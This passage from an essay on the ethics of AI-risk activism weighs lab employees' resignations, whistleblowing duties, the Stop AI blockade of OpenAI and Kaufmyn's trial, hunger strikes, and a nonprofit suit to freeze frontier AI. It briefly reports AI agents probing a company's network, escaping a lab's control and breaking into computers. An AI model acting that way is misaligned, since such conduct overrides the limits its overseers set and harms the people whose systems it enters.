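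How much a resignation slows a lab depends partly on how long the post stays empty and how productive the replacement is. Suppose a researcher who does 100 units of work a year leaves, and three months later the lab hires somebody 90 per cent as productive. The replacement does 67.5 units in the rest of that year, so the lab loses 32.5 units in the first year and 10 in each year after that. If the replacement came from a rival, the rival loses output too, and the departure slows the field by more than the lab's own loss. Outsiders do not have such figures for real labs, but the very high salaries that labs pay senior researchers suggest that these researchers are hard to replace.

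The argument also depends on people leaving one at a time. A lab that can replace one engineer in three months could not replace a tenth of its staff that quickly. Coxon told the Stanford audience that labs pay "lip service to slowing down" so that their employees don't leave en masse. He offered no proof, but if he is right, employees who might each achieve little by leaving individually could still achieve a good deal by agreeing to leave under the same conditions.

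Anthropic's theory of the race is the same argument applied to a whole company. According to this theory, if Anthropic stopped, a less careful lab would build the technology instead. That is true only if rivals are close behind and less careful, and the argument also requires that Anthropic's own progress not make them hurry. Coxon's proposal to let competitors catch up assumes that Anthropic is ahead. With a six-month lead, Anthropic could pause for up to six months before anyone passed it, so competition would not rule out a pause of that length, though it is a better reason against stopping for good.

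### Influence from inside

Other employees stay because they hope to make the lab safer. To justify staying for this reason, an employee needs to show that she can affect decisions, that she has changed some, and that those changes outweigh what her work adds to the danger. William Saunders could point to one such change, the release commitment that he and his colleagues won from OpenAI.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes an argument between Amodei and the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin over how much Anthropic's concern for safety affects its conduct. Amodei cites Anthropic's support for SB 53, a delay to its Mythos model, aggressive filtering of dangerous biological information, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that such decisions cost the company a lot. But Calvin notes that Anthropic dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own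 if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic also circulated a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

Amodei's list is evidence that a lab will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but it does not show that any employee's presence led to those choices. Anthropic might have made the same choices to please regulators or customers. A recorded staff objection followed by a change to a release plan would be better evidence. A comparison of labs that employ many worried people with labs that employ few would also help. Few outsiders can see such records, and employees who can see them have an interest in believing that their own work matters.

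The argument for staying fails for an employee whose job gives her no say, or whose managers listen to her but don't change their plans. It also fails over time if she hasn't decided in advance what would make her leave. Some critics also think the work of safety staff helps to sell risky products.

At Stanford, Coxon said he was "not sure" that leaving was right and that he might have achieved more by staying to do safety research. But later in November he said there was not enough time for such research, and that only political action would slow the labs. He had been at Anthropic for four months, so he probably had little influence there, while his warning drew responses from politicians. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the former British Treasury minister Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence. Coxon could not have counted on these responses, however,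 and an engineer thinking of resigning today should expect a reception closer to Sharma's.

People who stay often say both that they are replaceable and that they have influence. Both can be true only if the lab could easily find someone else to do their technical work, but not someone equally conscientious. George could make both claims, since his replacement would be a zealot. But if he then did everything the zealot would have done, his presence would have made the laboratory no safer.

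Lepora and Goodin discuss a case in which staying was harder to judge. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies fed and treated refugees in camps that the killers controlled, and some of the aid strengthened the killers. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other organisations stayed because the refugees needed them. Lepora and Goodin think that a person can be complicit and still be right to stay if enough good comes of it. The same could be true of a safety engineer at a reckless lab. Her reasons may justify staying, but she is still answerable for what her work contributes, and she has to keep checking that staying does the good she expects.

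### When an employee must speak out

The philosopher Richard De George set out the best-known conditions for whistleblowing in the early 1980s, while writing about engineers and dangerous products. The first three make it permissible, and all five together make it a duty:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to her immediate superior.
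3. If her superior did nothing effective, she has tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and that the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

De George treats whistleblowing as a way to prevent harm, so it resembles the rescue at the pond. Michael Davis objects to this in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). Whistleblowers often suffer more than people usually demand of a rescuer. They also seldom prevent the harm, and sometimes there is no harm left to prevent. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the rocket maker Morton Thiokol, opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. He gave his most important evidence to the official inquiry after the shuttle had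 broken apart, killing its seven crew members. Many people feel that he still had a duty to tell the inquiry what he knew.

Davis thinks an employee's duty to speak comes from complicity. She must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, the organisation is engaged in serious wrongdoing, and her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. Her beliefs about the wrong and her part in it must be justified and true. She need not expect to succeed, and the wrong need not cause harm in the usual sense. On this view, Boisjoly had to speak because silence would have made him part of his company's attempt to obscure what had happened.

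Suppose the lab in the opening case keeps its test results secret and prepares to release the agent. A safety engineer ran the tests, has the logs, and has objected to her manager and the board without effect. A product engineer who is connecting the agent to customers' calendars heard about the break-ins from a colleague and has no documents.

| Question | Safety engineer | Product engineer |
|---|---|---|
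| May she go public, according to De George? | Yes, because she has tried the internal channels | Not until she has raised the danger internally |
| Must she, according to De George? | Yes, if a regulator is likely to act on her logs | No, because she lacks documented evidence |
| Must she, according to Davis? | Yes, if the lab uses her work to support the release | Yes, once she has good grounds for believing the story, because her work helps to put the agent into use |
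| Does SB 53 protect her? | Yes, if the danger is severe enough and she reports to a body the Act names | Probably not |

Davis's theory gives a strange result if the safety engineer's work only ever reduced the danger and the lab ignored that work. She is not contributing to the wrong, so she has no duty based on complicity, although she knows more about the danger than almost anyone. De George's theory gives a better result for her, as does the duty that comes with her job, since she accepted the task of finding such dangers. His theory is less convincing about the product engineer. If she later obtains the logs but doubts that anyone will act on them, his fifth condition releases her from the duty to go public even while she continues to work on the agent.

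De George and Davis may be describing two separate duties. De George explains when an employee must prevent harm that her company is about to do, and Davis explains when she must stop contributing to it through her own work. The safety engineer can have only the duty to prevent harm, while the product engineer may start with only the duty to stop contributing, which she could partly meet by refusing to work on the release.

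Both theories apply more easily to a specific failure than to the danger of human extinction. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders had records of agents probing the company's network, which an impartial observer could have judged. Nobody can produce such records for Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe. Both figures are expert judgments. An employee who agrees with them may warn the public, but De George's fourth condition would not require her to.

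Coxon resigned in protest, and Axios used the term loosely when it called him a whistleblower. He revealed no hidden wrongdoing and mostly repeated, with unusual force, what other researchers had already said in public. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and he has said that he will keep to his confidentiality agreement. His resignation did not need to meet De George's conditions to be justified.

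### Should critics stigmatise lab employees?

In 2025, contributors to an online forum about AI risk argued over whether critics should treat people who work at leading labs as wrongdoers. One contributor wanted critics to denounce and ostracise these employees, but to offer them a way back if they left and told the public what they had seen. He thought people who warned of extinction but stayed friendly with those causing the risk would seem not to believe their own warnings. He also thought a decade of polite persuasion had failed and that high pay was leading employees to ignore their doubts. He compared AI with tobacco, which kills about eight million people a year, and said superintelligence could kill eight billion.

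The comparison depends on how likely the catastrophe is. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as tobacco kills in ten years. But tobacco is already killing people, while the probability of an AI catastrophe is disputed, and many lab employees believe their work reduces it.

An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable replied that he thought his work reduced the risk overall, though he gave about a 25 per cent chance that it was a terrible mistake. He said most of his colleagues were ordinary or well-meaning people who did not expect to do the harm their critics feared. Other contributors pointed out that calling somebody evil makes it harder for him to change his mind gradually, and that a critic who ostracises someone by mistake has wronged him. An alignment researcher at OpenAI objected to comparisons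 with Nazis, which made him less willing to talk to the critics.

Some participants took a middle position: they would condemn the work or the company's aims, but not every employee's character. The Anthropic employee accepted that critics could reasonably accuse many lab workers of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this could be a serious moral failing. One critic added that people who help to build something disastrous have a duty to help repair the harm even if they meant well, much as an employee of a fraudulent company should help the customers it cheated.

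The known facts support a charge of negligence better than a charge of evil. Negligence uses the standard of reasonable care that Heather Douglas applied to scientists, and it lets critics distinguish between employees. A junior engineer who has never thought about the danger may be negligent, but one who has studied it, raised objections and set conditions for leaving probably isn't, even if she judged wrongly. Stigma attached to the employer would fall equally on both, and on the safety engineer whom the critics may need as a witness.

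Iris Marion Young worried that blame makes people defensive, and the OpenAI researcher's reply is a small example. The reply does not settle whether stigma would reduce the number of people who join labs, and nobody in the dispute had good evidence about this. The claim that employees don't believe in the danger has become weaker since 2025, because more than a thousand of them have signed a statement that it is real. An employee who signed and then keeps quiet when her own lab skips a safeguard can no longer say she hadn't thought about the risk. If she knows the risk is unjustified and helps to impose it anyway, her conduct is more accurately called reckless.

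## The blockade of OpenAI and the trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, joined protesters who chained shut the front door of OpenAI's headquarters on February 22, 2025. She believes that AI could soon kill everyone. She did not work at an AI lab, so she could not quit in protest, as an employee who thought the lab reckless could. A jury convicted her in June 2026, and she went to jail in August. Even if she is right about the danger, she may not have been entitled to break the law, and others who share her belief may have no duty to act as she did.

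### A padlock on a Saturday

Kaufmyn is an organiser for Stop AI, a small Bay Area group. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) quotes its interim leader, Matthew Hall, who calls the group nonviolent and says it wants a permanent global ban on developing artificial superintelligence. Stop AI members had been blocking OpenAI's doors since October 2024. At the February protest, KQED reports, co-founder Sam Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they would put their bodies on the line to try to stop the company from building its AI. Another member, Guido Reichstadter, claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat. He then locked a steel chain through the door handles, on a Saturday when the offices were closed.

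The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* gives the prosecution's account of what happened next. OpenAI called 911. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain. The district attorney charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at the scene of a riot.

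In November 2025, a member of the defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. A judge quashed it in December. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, Kaufmyn's lawyers hoped to reissue it so that Altman could testify about the dangers of AI. His testimony would probably have added little, because he had already said in public that the worst case was "lights out for all of us", and he was very unlikely to testify that the blockade had made that outcome less likely.

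The defence called Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that he argued anyone developing more capable AI should have to meet rigorous safety guarantees. The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. The court sentenced her to 14 days in jail, which custody credits cut to seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service.

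IBTimes UK and Democracy Now! both say Kaufmyn is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI. That can be true only if it means jailed after a conviction, because Reichstadter was already in the county jail in December 2025, accused of violating a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

Reports differ on the business interference count. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* lists it among the convictions, as does IBTimes UK, but both rely on the district attorney's announcement, which came before the sentencing. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, later said that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed that count "because of first amendment issues", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The jury probably convicted her on four counts and the judge then dismissed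 this one, which would reconcile the accounts, though the claim that he dismissed it comes from her lawyer.

It is unclear whether the jury rejected Kaufmyn's necessity defence or never had the chance to consider it. The defence holds that breaking the law was justified because it was needed to avert a greater harm. A California judge puts it to the jury only if there is substantial evidence for every element, which is why Kaufmyn said before the trial, "If we get the necessity defense". IBTimes UK reports that the jury rejected her argument that she had to act, but the district attorney's announcement does not mention it. Begert evidently allowed some evidence about the danger, since Russell testified, but he may still have declined to instruct the jurors on necessity.

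### The six elements of necessity

Under California's standard jury instruction, a defendant who pleads necessity must prove that each of these is more likely than not:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her act did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
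5. A reasonable person would have believed so too.
6. She had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

The bystander who cuts the lock on the sluice controls to save a child from rising water would satisfy all six elements. Kaufmyn easily satisfies the last one, because she had no part in building OpenAI's models. An OpenAI engineer chained to the same door might not satisfy it. The greater-danger element is only slightly harder. A chain across a door can trap people in a fire, and the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, accused the protesters of endangering public safety. But the risk at a closed office was small, especially compared with human extinction.

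The emergency requirement is much harder to meet. California courts require a threat of harm in the immediate future, which leaves the defendant only a little time to consider alternatives. In November 2025 Kaufmyn told reporters that she and her co-defendants saw "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". The near end of that range, November 2026, was 21 months after the blockade.

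Her best reply is that the date of the harm matters less than the date of the last chance to prevent it. The criminal law scholar Paul Robinson imagines a crew who discover a slow leak soon after leaving port, but whose captain refuses to turn back. The ship will not sink for days, but by then it will be too far out to return, so the crew must act now. Reichstadter similarly argues that AI companies are pushing everyone towards a cliff and that "no one knows how close that edge is".

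Robinson's example is a good reason not to interpret imminence too strictly. However, the crew in it know roughly where the point of no return is, and Reichstadter says that nobody knows this about AI. Without evidence that February 22 was close to the last opportunity, his argument would apply equally well to every other day until the labs stopped, and the emergency defence would become a standing permission to block their doors. The attack on Hugging Face has since made the danger of losing control of AI more believable, but it came after the verdict and does not show that there was an emergency on that Saturday.

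Kaufmyn also had legal alternatives, including one the police offered her a few feet away. Campaigners can lobby for a ban, as Connor Leahy did on Democracy Now! when he urged governments to treat building superintelligence like building a nuclear bomb. They can also sue, as four nonprofits did in November 2026 to make five AI companies freeze capabilities at current levels (Ngugi (2026), in *Four Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, and SpaceXAI*).

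Stop AI could reply that a legal alternative has to be adequate, and that none of these has worked. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking labs to pause their largest experiments for six months, and no leading lab paused. American courts are often unsympathetic to this argument. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters against American policy in El Salvador had splashed fake blood around a tax office in Arizona. A federal appeal court ruled that they always had a legal alternative, because they could petition Congress. The ruling doesn't bind California's courts, and it seems too strict, because a petition that is certain to fail is not an alternative. A fairer test would compare the lawful methods with the illegal one. If petitions were inadequate because labs ignored them, the defence still needed a reason to think that a padlock would work better.

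It is hard to find any work that the blockade prevented, because the office was already closed. Even if the protesters had kept everyone out for a full working day, OpenAI would have lost one day in about 250, or 0.4 per cent of its working year, and less if people worked from home, while its rivals would have lost no time.

California's instruction has no separate element for effectiveness, but it requires a reasonable belief that the act was necessary to prevent the harm. An act that cannot prevent a harm is not necessary to prevent it. Russell's testimony could help show that fearing superintelligence was reasonable, but not that chaining the door was a reasonable way to prevent it.

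The defendants were relying on publicity instead. Reichstadter said their blockades had drawn attention around the world, and KQED reports that the three defendants took their charges to trial to raise awareness. Publicity might eventually lead to a law against superintelligence, but only if journalists, voters and legislators in several countries all act on it. The necessity defense is hard to apply when preventing the harm depends on so many other people's choices. Gazetteer SF also found that Stop AI had struggled to gain support in San Francisco, and it was the only outlet to attend the group's press conference on the morning of the trial.

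### Climate protesters in Boston and Minnesota

Two climate cases from 2018 seem to offer more hope for the necessity defence. In Boston, 13 people who had tried to stop the construction of a gas pipeline were due to stand trial. Prosecutors reduced the criminal charges to civil infractions, which left very little at stake and meant that there was no jury. The defendants briefly told Judge Mary Ann Driscoll why they had acted, and she found them not responsible by reason of necessity. She heard no expert witnesses, and her decision does not bind other courts.

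The Minnesota case began on October 11, 2016, when five activists known as the valve turners set out to shut down the five pipelines that carried tar-sands oil from Canada into the United States. Stephenson (2018), in *This Landmark Trial of Climate Activists*, describes how they closed emergency valves by hand in four states and waited for the police. In a letter to President Obama, they said no plausible legal means remained. Their action suited a necessity defence better than the blockade of OpenAI did, because closing a valve stops the oil, at least for some hours.

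The Minnesota judge agreed to let two of the activists, Emily Johnston and Annette Klapstein, argue necessity, and the state's higher courts let his decision stand. But the jury never heard the defence, because the judge acquitted them after the prosecution had presented its evidence and failed to prove that they damaged the pipeline. The case established that a judge may be willing to put climate necessity to a jury, but not that a jury would accept it.

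Courts in North Dakota, Montana and Washington were less accommodating, and juries there convicted valve turners. A Washington appeal court later overturned Ken Ward's conviction because the trial judge had not let him argue necessity. It thought jurors should decide whether his legal alternatives were reasonable. This ruling is the most useful of these for a protester like Kaufmyn, but it doesn't bind California courts either, and Ward could offer more evidence about global warming than anybody yet has about extinction from AI.

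### What the verdict leaves open

A conviction does not show that Kaufmyn acted wrongly. Courts have reasons to keep the necessity defence narrow, and those reasons have little to do with the merits of any one protest. Jurors cannot settle the future of AI in a trespass case, and courts could not administer a rule that excused everyone with an alarming forecast. The law can therefore reasonably punish some people who did nothing morally wrong.

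John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), describes civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or policies. Those who commit it accept the legal consequences to show that they respect the law in general. Kaufmyn fits this description well, since she acted openly, waited for the police and said before the trial that she was willing to accept the consequences. The AI researcher David Krueger suggested that people might remember her as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk", a comparison she has played down. Parks disobeyed the segregation rule she objected to, whereas Kaufmyn does not object to trespass laws. But when no law forbids the danger that people are protesting against, they have no unjust rule to break.

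The offices were empty, which hurt Kaufmyn's legal plea but helps her moral case, because the blockade harmed almost nobody. OpenAI lost a little control over its entrance, and the police lost some time. The blockade was very unlikely to prevent AI development, so it is best seen as a way of addressing the public. That seems permissible for a cause this serious, at least if the protesters had good grounds for their fear. A blockade that kept hundreds of employees from their work every day would need a much stronger justification, because the protesters would be trying to force a result that they had not persuaded anyone to accept.

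### Delmas's duty to resist

Reichstadter says that "everyone who understands this threat" has a responsibility to take direct, nonviolent action immediately. The political philosopher Candice Delmas gives the most developed argument for this kind of duty in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), though she writes about injustice, not AI.

Delmas starts with the reasons philosophers usually give for obeying the law: a duty to support just institutions, fairness towards fellow citizens who obey, a duty to rescue people from serious danger, and the obligations of belonging to a political community. Delmas argues that anyone who accepts one of these reasons must also accept its consequences when the law causes or tolerates injustice. For example, if citizens should obey the law because it protects people from danger, they can hardly owe the same obedience when it leaves people in danger. They may then have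 to resist, sometimes by breaking the law. Delmas also thinks that resistance need not always be civil in Rawls's sense. In some circumstances, people may resist covertly or try to escape punishment.

The argument from rescue fits Kaufmyn best, because it applies a bystander's duty to save a child drowning in a pond to a much larger danger. If the labs are endangering everyone and governments let them continue, people who can reduce the danger without unreasonable sacrifice should do so, even if they have never worked for a lab.

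But the conclusion is only that people should resist. Delmas counts many lawful activities as resistance, so someone who writes to her representative or helps organise a march may have done her duty. Reichstadter also needs the premise that direct action is the only option that would help, or clearly the best one, and the history of the blockade gives that premise little support. Kaufmyn herself said after her conviction that Stop AI was turning its attention to San Francisco's legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

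Delmas's theory already accounts for the objection that some people would lose too much by resisting. Kaufmyn was retired, had been jailed before for other causes and expected a short sentence. A nurse with the same conviction could lose her licence, and an immigrant could lose the right to stay in the country. Even if the blockade was a good idea, joining it could not have been a duty for all of them.

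A more serious objection is that the protesters lack democratic authority. Elected governments have so far allowed AI development to continue, and about 20 people in San Francisco have no mandate to overrule them. The legal scholar Daniel Markovits argues in *Democratic Disobedience* (2005) that protest can repair a democracy when the political process has failed to consider an important question properly. Kaufmyn could add that nobody voted to let OpenAI take risks with their lives. Markovits's argument is persuasive when protesters want to reopen a debate, but it does not cover those who would keep obstructing the labs after voters had considered the danger and decided to accept it. Kaufmyn's wish to "sound the alarm" fits the aim of reopening debate, but Kirchner's promise to try to prevent OpenAI from building its system is closer to continued obstruction.

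A third difficulty is that informed people disagree about the risk. Delmas's main examples, such as racial oppression, are injustices that were already happening, whereas extinction is a forecast, and people with the opposite forecast can use the same reasoning. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year. Someone convinced that advanced AI will cure it could count each month of delay as about 800,000 deaths, and conclude that he must chain the doors of a regulator that wants to slow the labs down. Kaufmyn would want him to consider that he might be wrong, but he could ask her to do the same.

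This disagreement affects how much the duty requires, but does not cancel it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 can agree that it is worth spending one evening reading the evidence and another writing to a legislator. But they do not agree about imposing burdens on people who reject both estimates. The case for methods that leave the decision to others is stronger when the danger is less certain.

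### Thirty days without food

In September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to the technology's development. In *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, Reichstadter told Wilkins that no company had a right to endanger his life and his family's. Gazetteer SF reports that he ended the strike after 30 days, without a response from Amodei, because his "body was beginning to shut down".

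Two other men, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, began a parallel hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi soon stopped on the advice of two doctors after he fainted, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). In late November 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic. December 2 was his tenth day (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*).

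Unlike a blockade, Reichstadter's protest kept nobody from work. He also broke no lock, so few people would deny that he was free to go on hunger strike. It is much harder to believe that he had a duty to. Singer's weaker principle would not require it, because a person's health is plainly of moral significance, and neither would Murphy's cap on fair shares. Singer's stronger principle might require a person to risk death to prevent extinction, but only if the strike would prevent it.

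There is little reason to think the hunger strike would work. A hunger strike can win attention or put pressure on someone who does not want to be blamed for a death. Pressure works only if the target cares about the striker and can grant the demand. Amodei could easily have agreed to a meeting, and perhaps he should have. He could not have ended development of the technology, because other labs would have continued. Any remaining benefit had to come through publicity, and Reichstadter might have gained more of that by spending the 30 days speaking and organising instead.

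The sacrifice also affected people who had not chosen it. Reichstadter had left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign, and he says he is away from them because he wants them to have a future. A parent may make that choice, as soldiers and aid workers do. But if the duty to resist required parents to make it, that duty would override nearly every other obligation people have, based on a forecast they cannot check.

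Kaufmyn has asked people to imagine believing what she believes and then say what they would do. Pho observes that AI safety advocates are less open to drastic measures than their urgency would suggest. Most of them may believe in the danger but doubt that a hunger strike outside an office would reduce it. A person who thought the world had three years left would have good reason to spend them on whatever was most likely to help, which is seldom the most painful option.

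### Sam Kirchner and violent listeners

Activists who hold labs responsible for foreseeable harm have to accept the same standard for themselves. Kirchner, who had spoken through the bullhorn at the blockade, left Stop AI in November 2025. IBTimes UK, citing The Guardian, reports that members had disagreed over whether to remain non-violent. On November 21, Kirchner missed a court hearing, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. OpenAI locked down its offices that day because of threats that the authorities believed he had made. The next day, Stop AI said publicly that he had assaulted a fellow member and that it feared he might get a weapon to use against AI company employees.

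Kirchner disappeared after San Francisco police warned that he was potentially violent. When Kaufmyn's trial began, nobody in Stop AI had seen him since, according to Gazetteer SF. These are accusations, and none of the reports describes him attacking anyone at OpenAI. But they raise the question of how responsible his former colleagues would have been if he had.

Most of the blame would have been the attacker's, since a human, unlike an AI agent, can choose otherwise. American law strongly protects speakers for this reason. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish a speaker for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

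People can have a moral duty to take more care than the law requires. At the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, Krueger said that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads" and urged people to take direct, non-violent action. The metaphor conflicts with the advice, because almost everyone thinks that a person with a gun to his head may use force to save himself. Reichstadter's appeal to a right to protect one's own life has the same problem. Both men have explicitly called for non-violence, so neither is inciting violence, but a listener could accept their description of the danger and still reject non-violence.

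Campaigners therefore need to explain why the limit holds. Stop AI's website says that non-violent movements can reach their goals quickly when enough people cooperate (UnHerd (2026)). This tactical reason is unlikely to restrain somebody who has watched a small group achieve very little. Comparing the stakes doesn't help either, because a simple calculation could justify killing an engineer on the basis of a made-up probability. If an attack had one chance in a billion of preventing eight billion deaths, it would save eight lives on average.

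A better argument against violence uses the weaknesses of the necessity plea. Nobody can show that the catastrophe is imminent, lawful methods remain, and killing or injuring one researcher would not stop a field with several competing labs. A campaigner who accepts this can reject violence without playing down the danger. But she has to be careful about claiming necessity for her own blockade. The more readily she treats the threat as immediate and the alternatives as exhausted, the weaker her case against someone who wants to go further. She can still say that a padlock injures nobody, and that any doubt about the forecast is a much stronger reason against an irreversible act than against a blockade.

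A speaker's responsibility grows with what she knows about a particular listener. She cannot vet everyone who might see a video, but the members of Stop AI knew Kirchner. Once they feared that he might attack someone, they had strong reason to warn the people at risk, as Szilard and Franck had in 1945. Their public statement gave that warning, although it did some damage to the group's reputation a few months before a trial at which the group hoped to present itself as peaceful. It is impossible to judge from the published accounts whether they should have noticed earlier.

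The statement could also have harmed the man it warned about if it was wrong. Stop AI said he "might" procure a weapon and that its members still cared about him. At the press conference, Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and asked him to get in touch. This was a reasonable way to warn people without claiming to know what he would do.

### When the warning is wrong

A warning about AI can also do harm if the danger is not real. Listeners may abandon their studies, spend their savings or damage their health, and governments may delay useful medicines. Campaigners should answer for some of this harm, though not for every forecast that fails. Someone who gives five independent warnings, each of a 20 per cent chance of disaster, will see no disaster about a third of the time, even if her estimates are perfect. She should not be blamed for that, because she described the risk correctly.

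Kaufmyn can control how well her claim matches her evidence. According to KQED, members of Stop AI often cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has said there is a 20 per cent chance that forms of AI now in development could "wipe us out". As KQED reports it, his figure has no three-year deadline, so it supports Kaufmyn's fear but not her timescale, which is what makes immediate action seem necessary. A campaigner who lets listeners combine Hinton's figure with the three-year deadline is giving them a more alarming forecast than his.

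Kaufmyn has said she began to feel vindicated as prominent politicians raised similar concerns. Their agreement may show that she was early, but she and they could both be wrong. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence because agents did escape a lab's control, though that is still far from extinction. If November 2028 passes without a catastrophe, she can truthfully say that a credible risk does not always come about. It would be easier to hold her to account if she said now what would make her lower her estimate.

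A campaigner is to blame for a false alarm if she knew her evidence was weak and hid it, or if she never took reasonable care to find out. This is Heather Douglas's standard for scientists, and it works better than punishing critics for every warning that turns out to be wrong, which would lead many people with good evidence to keep quiet. Labs and their defenders should meet the same standard when they reassure people, since a false reassurance can do more damage than a false alarm.

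## Four nonprofits sue to freeze AI development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop five AI companies from building systems more capable than the ones they already had. Wynd Kaufmyn wanted much the same outcome when she joined the blockade of OpenAI, but the nonprofits used legal means. They still have to explain why a court should listen to groups that neither run an AI company nor represent the state.

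### The complaint

The best known of the four is Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971. The Heat Initiative works on children's safety online, and the other two are the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for them. The nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and its foundation, and two SpaceX Super Intelligence companies, which make up Elon Musk's AI business.

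In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups rely on the statute that California itself used against OpenAI four days later. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
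- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their makers may be unable to contain.

Some of this has already happened. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the groups cite an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. No California statute forbids companies from developing superintelligence, so the groups argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and acting against state policy. They point to policies of promoting safe AI development, preventing nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

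The companies could reply that California's legislature considered catastrophic risk from AI in SB 53 and chose to make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, not to forbid them to build more capable models. However, the state's supreme court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that another law blocks an unfair competition claim only if that law bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 does not appear to do either.

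Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, describes the court order the groups want. It would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their most advanced ones on the day of the filing, and from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable AI. The companies could keep selling their existing products.

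A judge would have to decide what "more capable" means. A new model might be better at chemistry but worse at programming. It might also follow instructions more reliably, which would make it both safer and more useful. An order that forbade every improvement could prevent a company from replacing a model that exceeds its limits with one that stays within them.

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. As of November 13, no defendant had filed an answer and no court had ruled. There seems to have been no ruling since. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models, but the pause is voluntary and OpenAI can end it at any time.

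### The executives' own words

Much of the complaint quotes warnings from the people being sued. Sam Altman said in 2015, before he ran OpenAI, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that there was about a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Musk has talked of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper discusses harms that could permanently destroy humanity. The groups also quote former employees, including David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI. He warned in October that the risks were much larger than those of a nuclear meltdown, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*.

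These statements make it very hard for the companies to claim they didn't know about the risk, and a company can hardly dismiss its own chief executive as an alarmist. They are weaker evidence of how likely the harm is. Amodei's 25 per cent was about the whole future of AI, including what rivals, governments and terrorists do with it, so it isn't an estimate for Anthropic's next model. Altman's remark sounds at least half like a joke, because he went on to say that there would be great companies in the meantime.

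Anthropic most recently warned, in a November 10 filing for its sale of shares, that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Companies list remote dangers in such filings to prevent investors from later accusing them of hiding anything, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is. But it supports the groups' choice of remedy, since a promise of compensation is worth little if neither Anthropic nor its insurers could pay.

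The companies could answer that the groups quote selectively. Amodei also gave a 75 per cent chance that AI goes well, and a court that relies on his warning has some reason to believe this too. But this doesn't help him much, because it still leaves a 25 per cent chance that AI goes badly, and nobody would let a builder finish a tower that he said had the same chance of falling.

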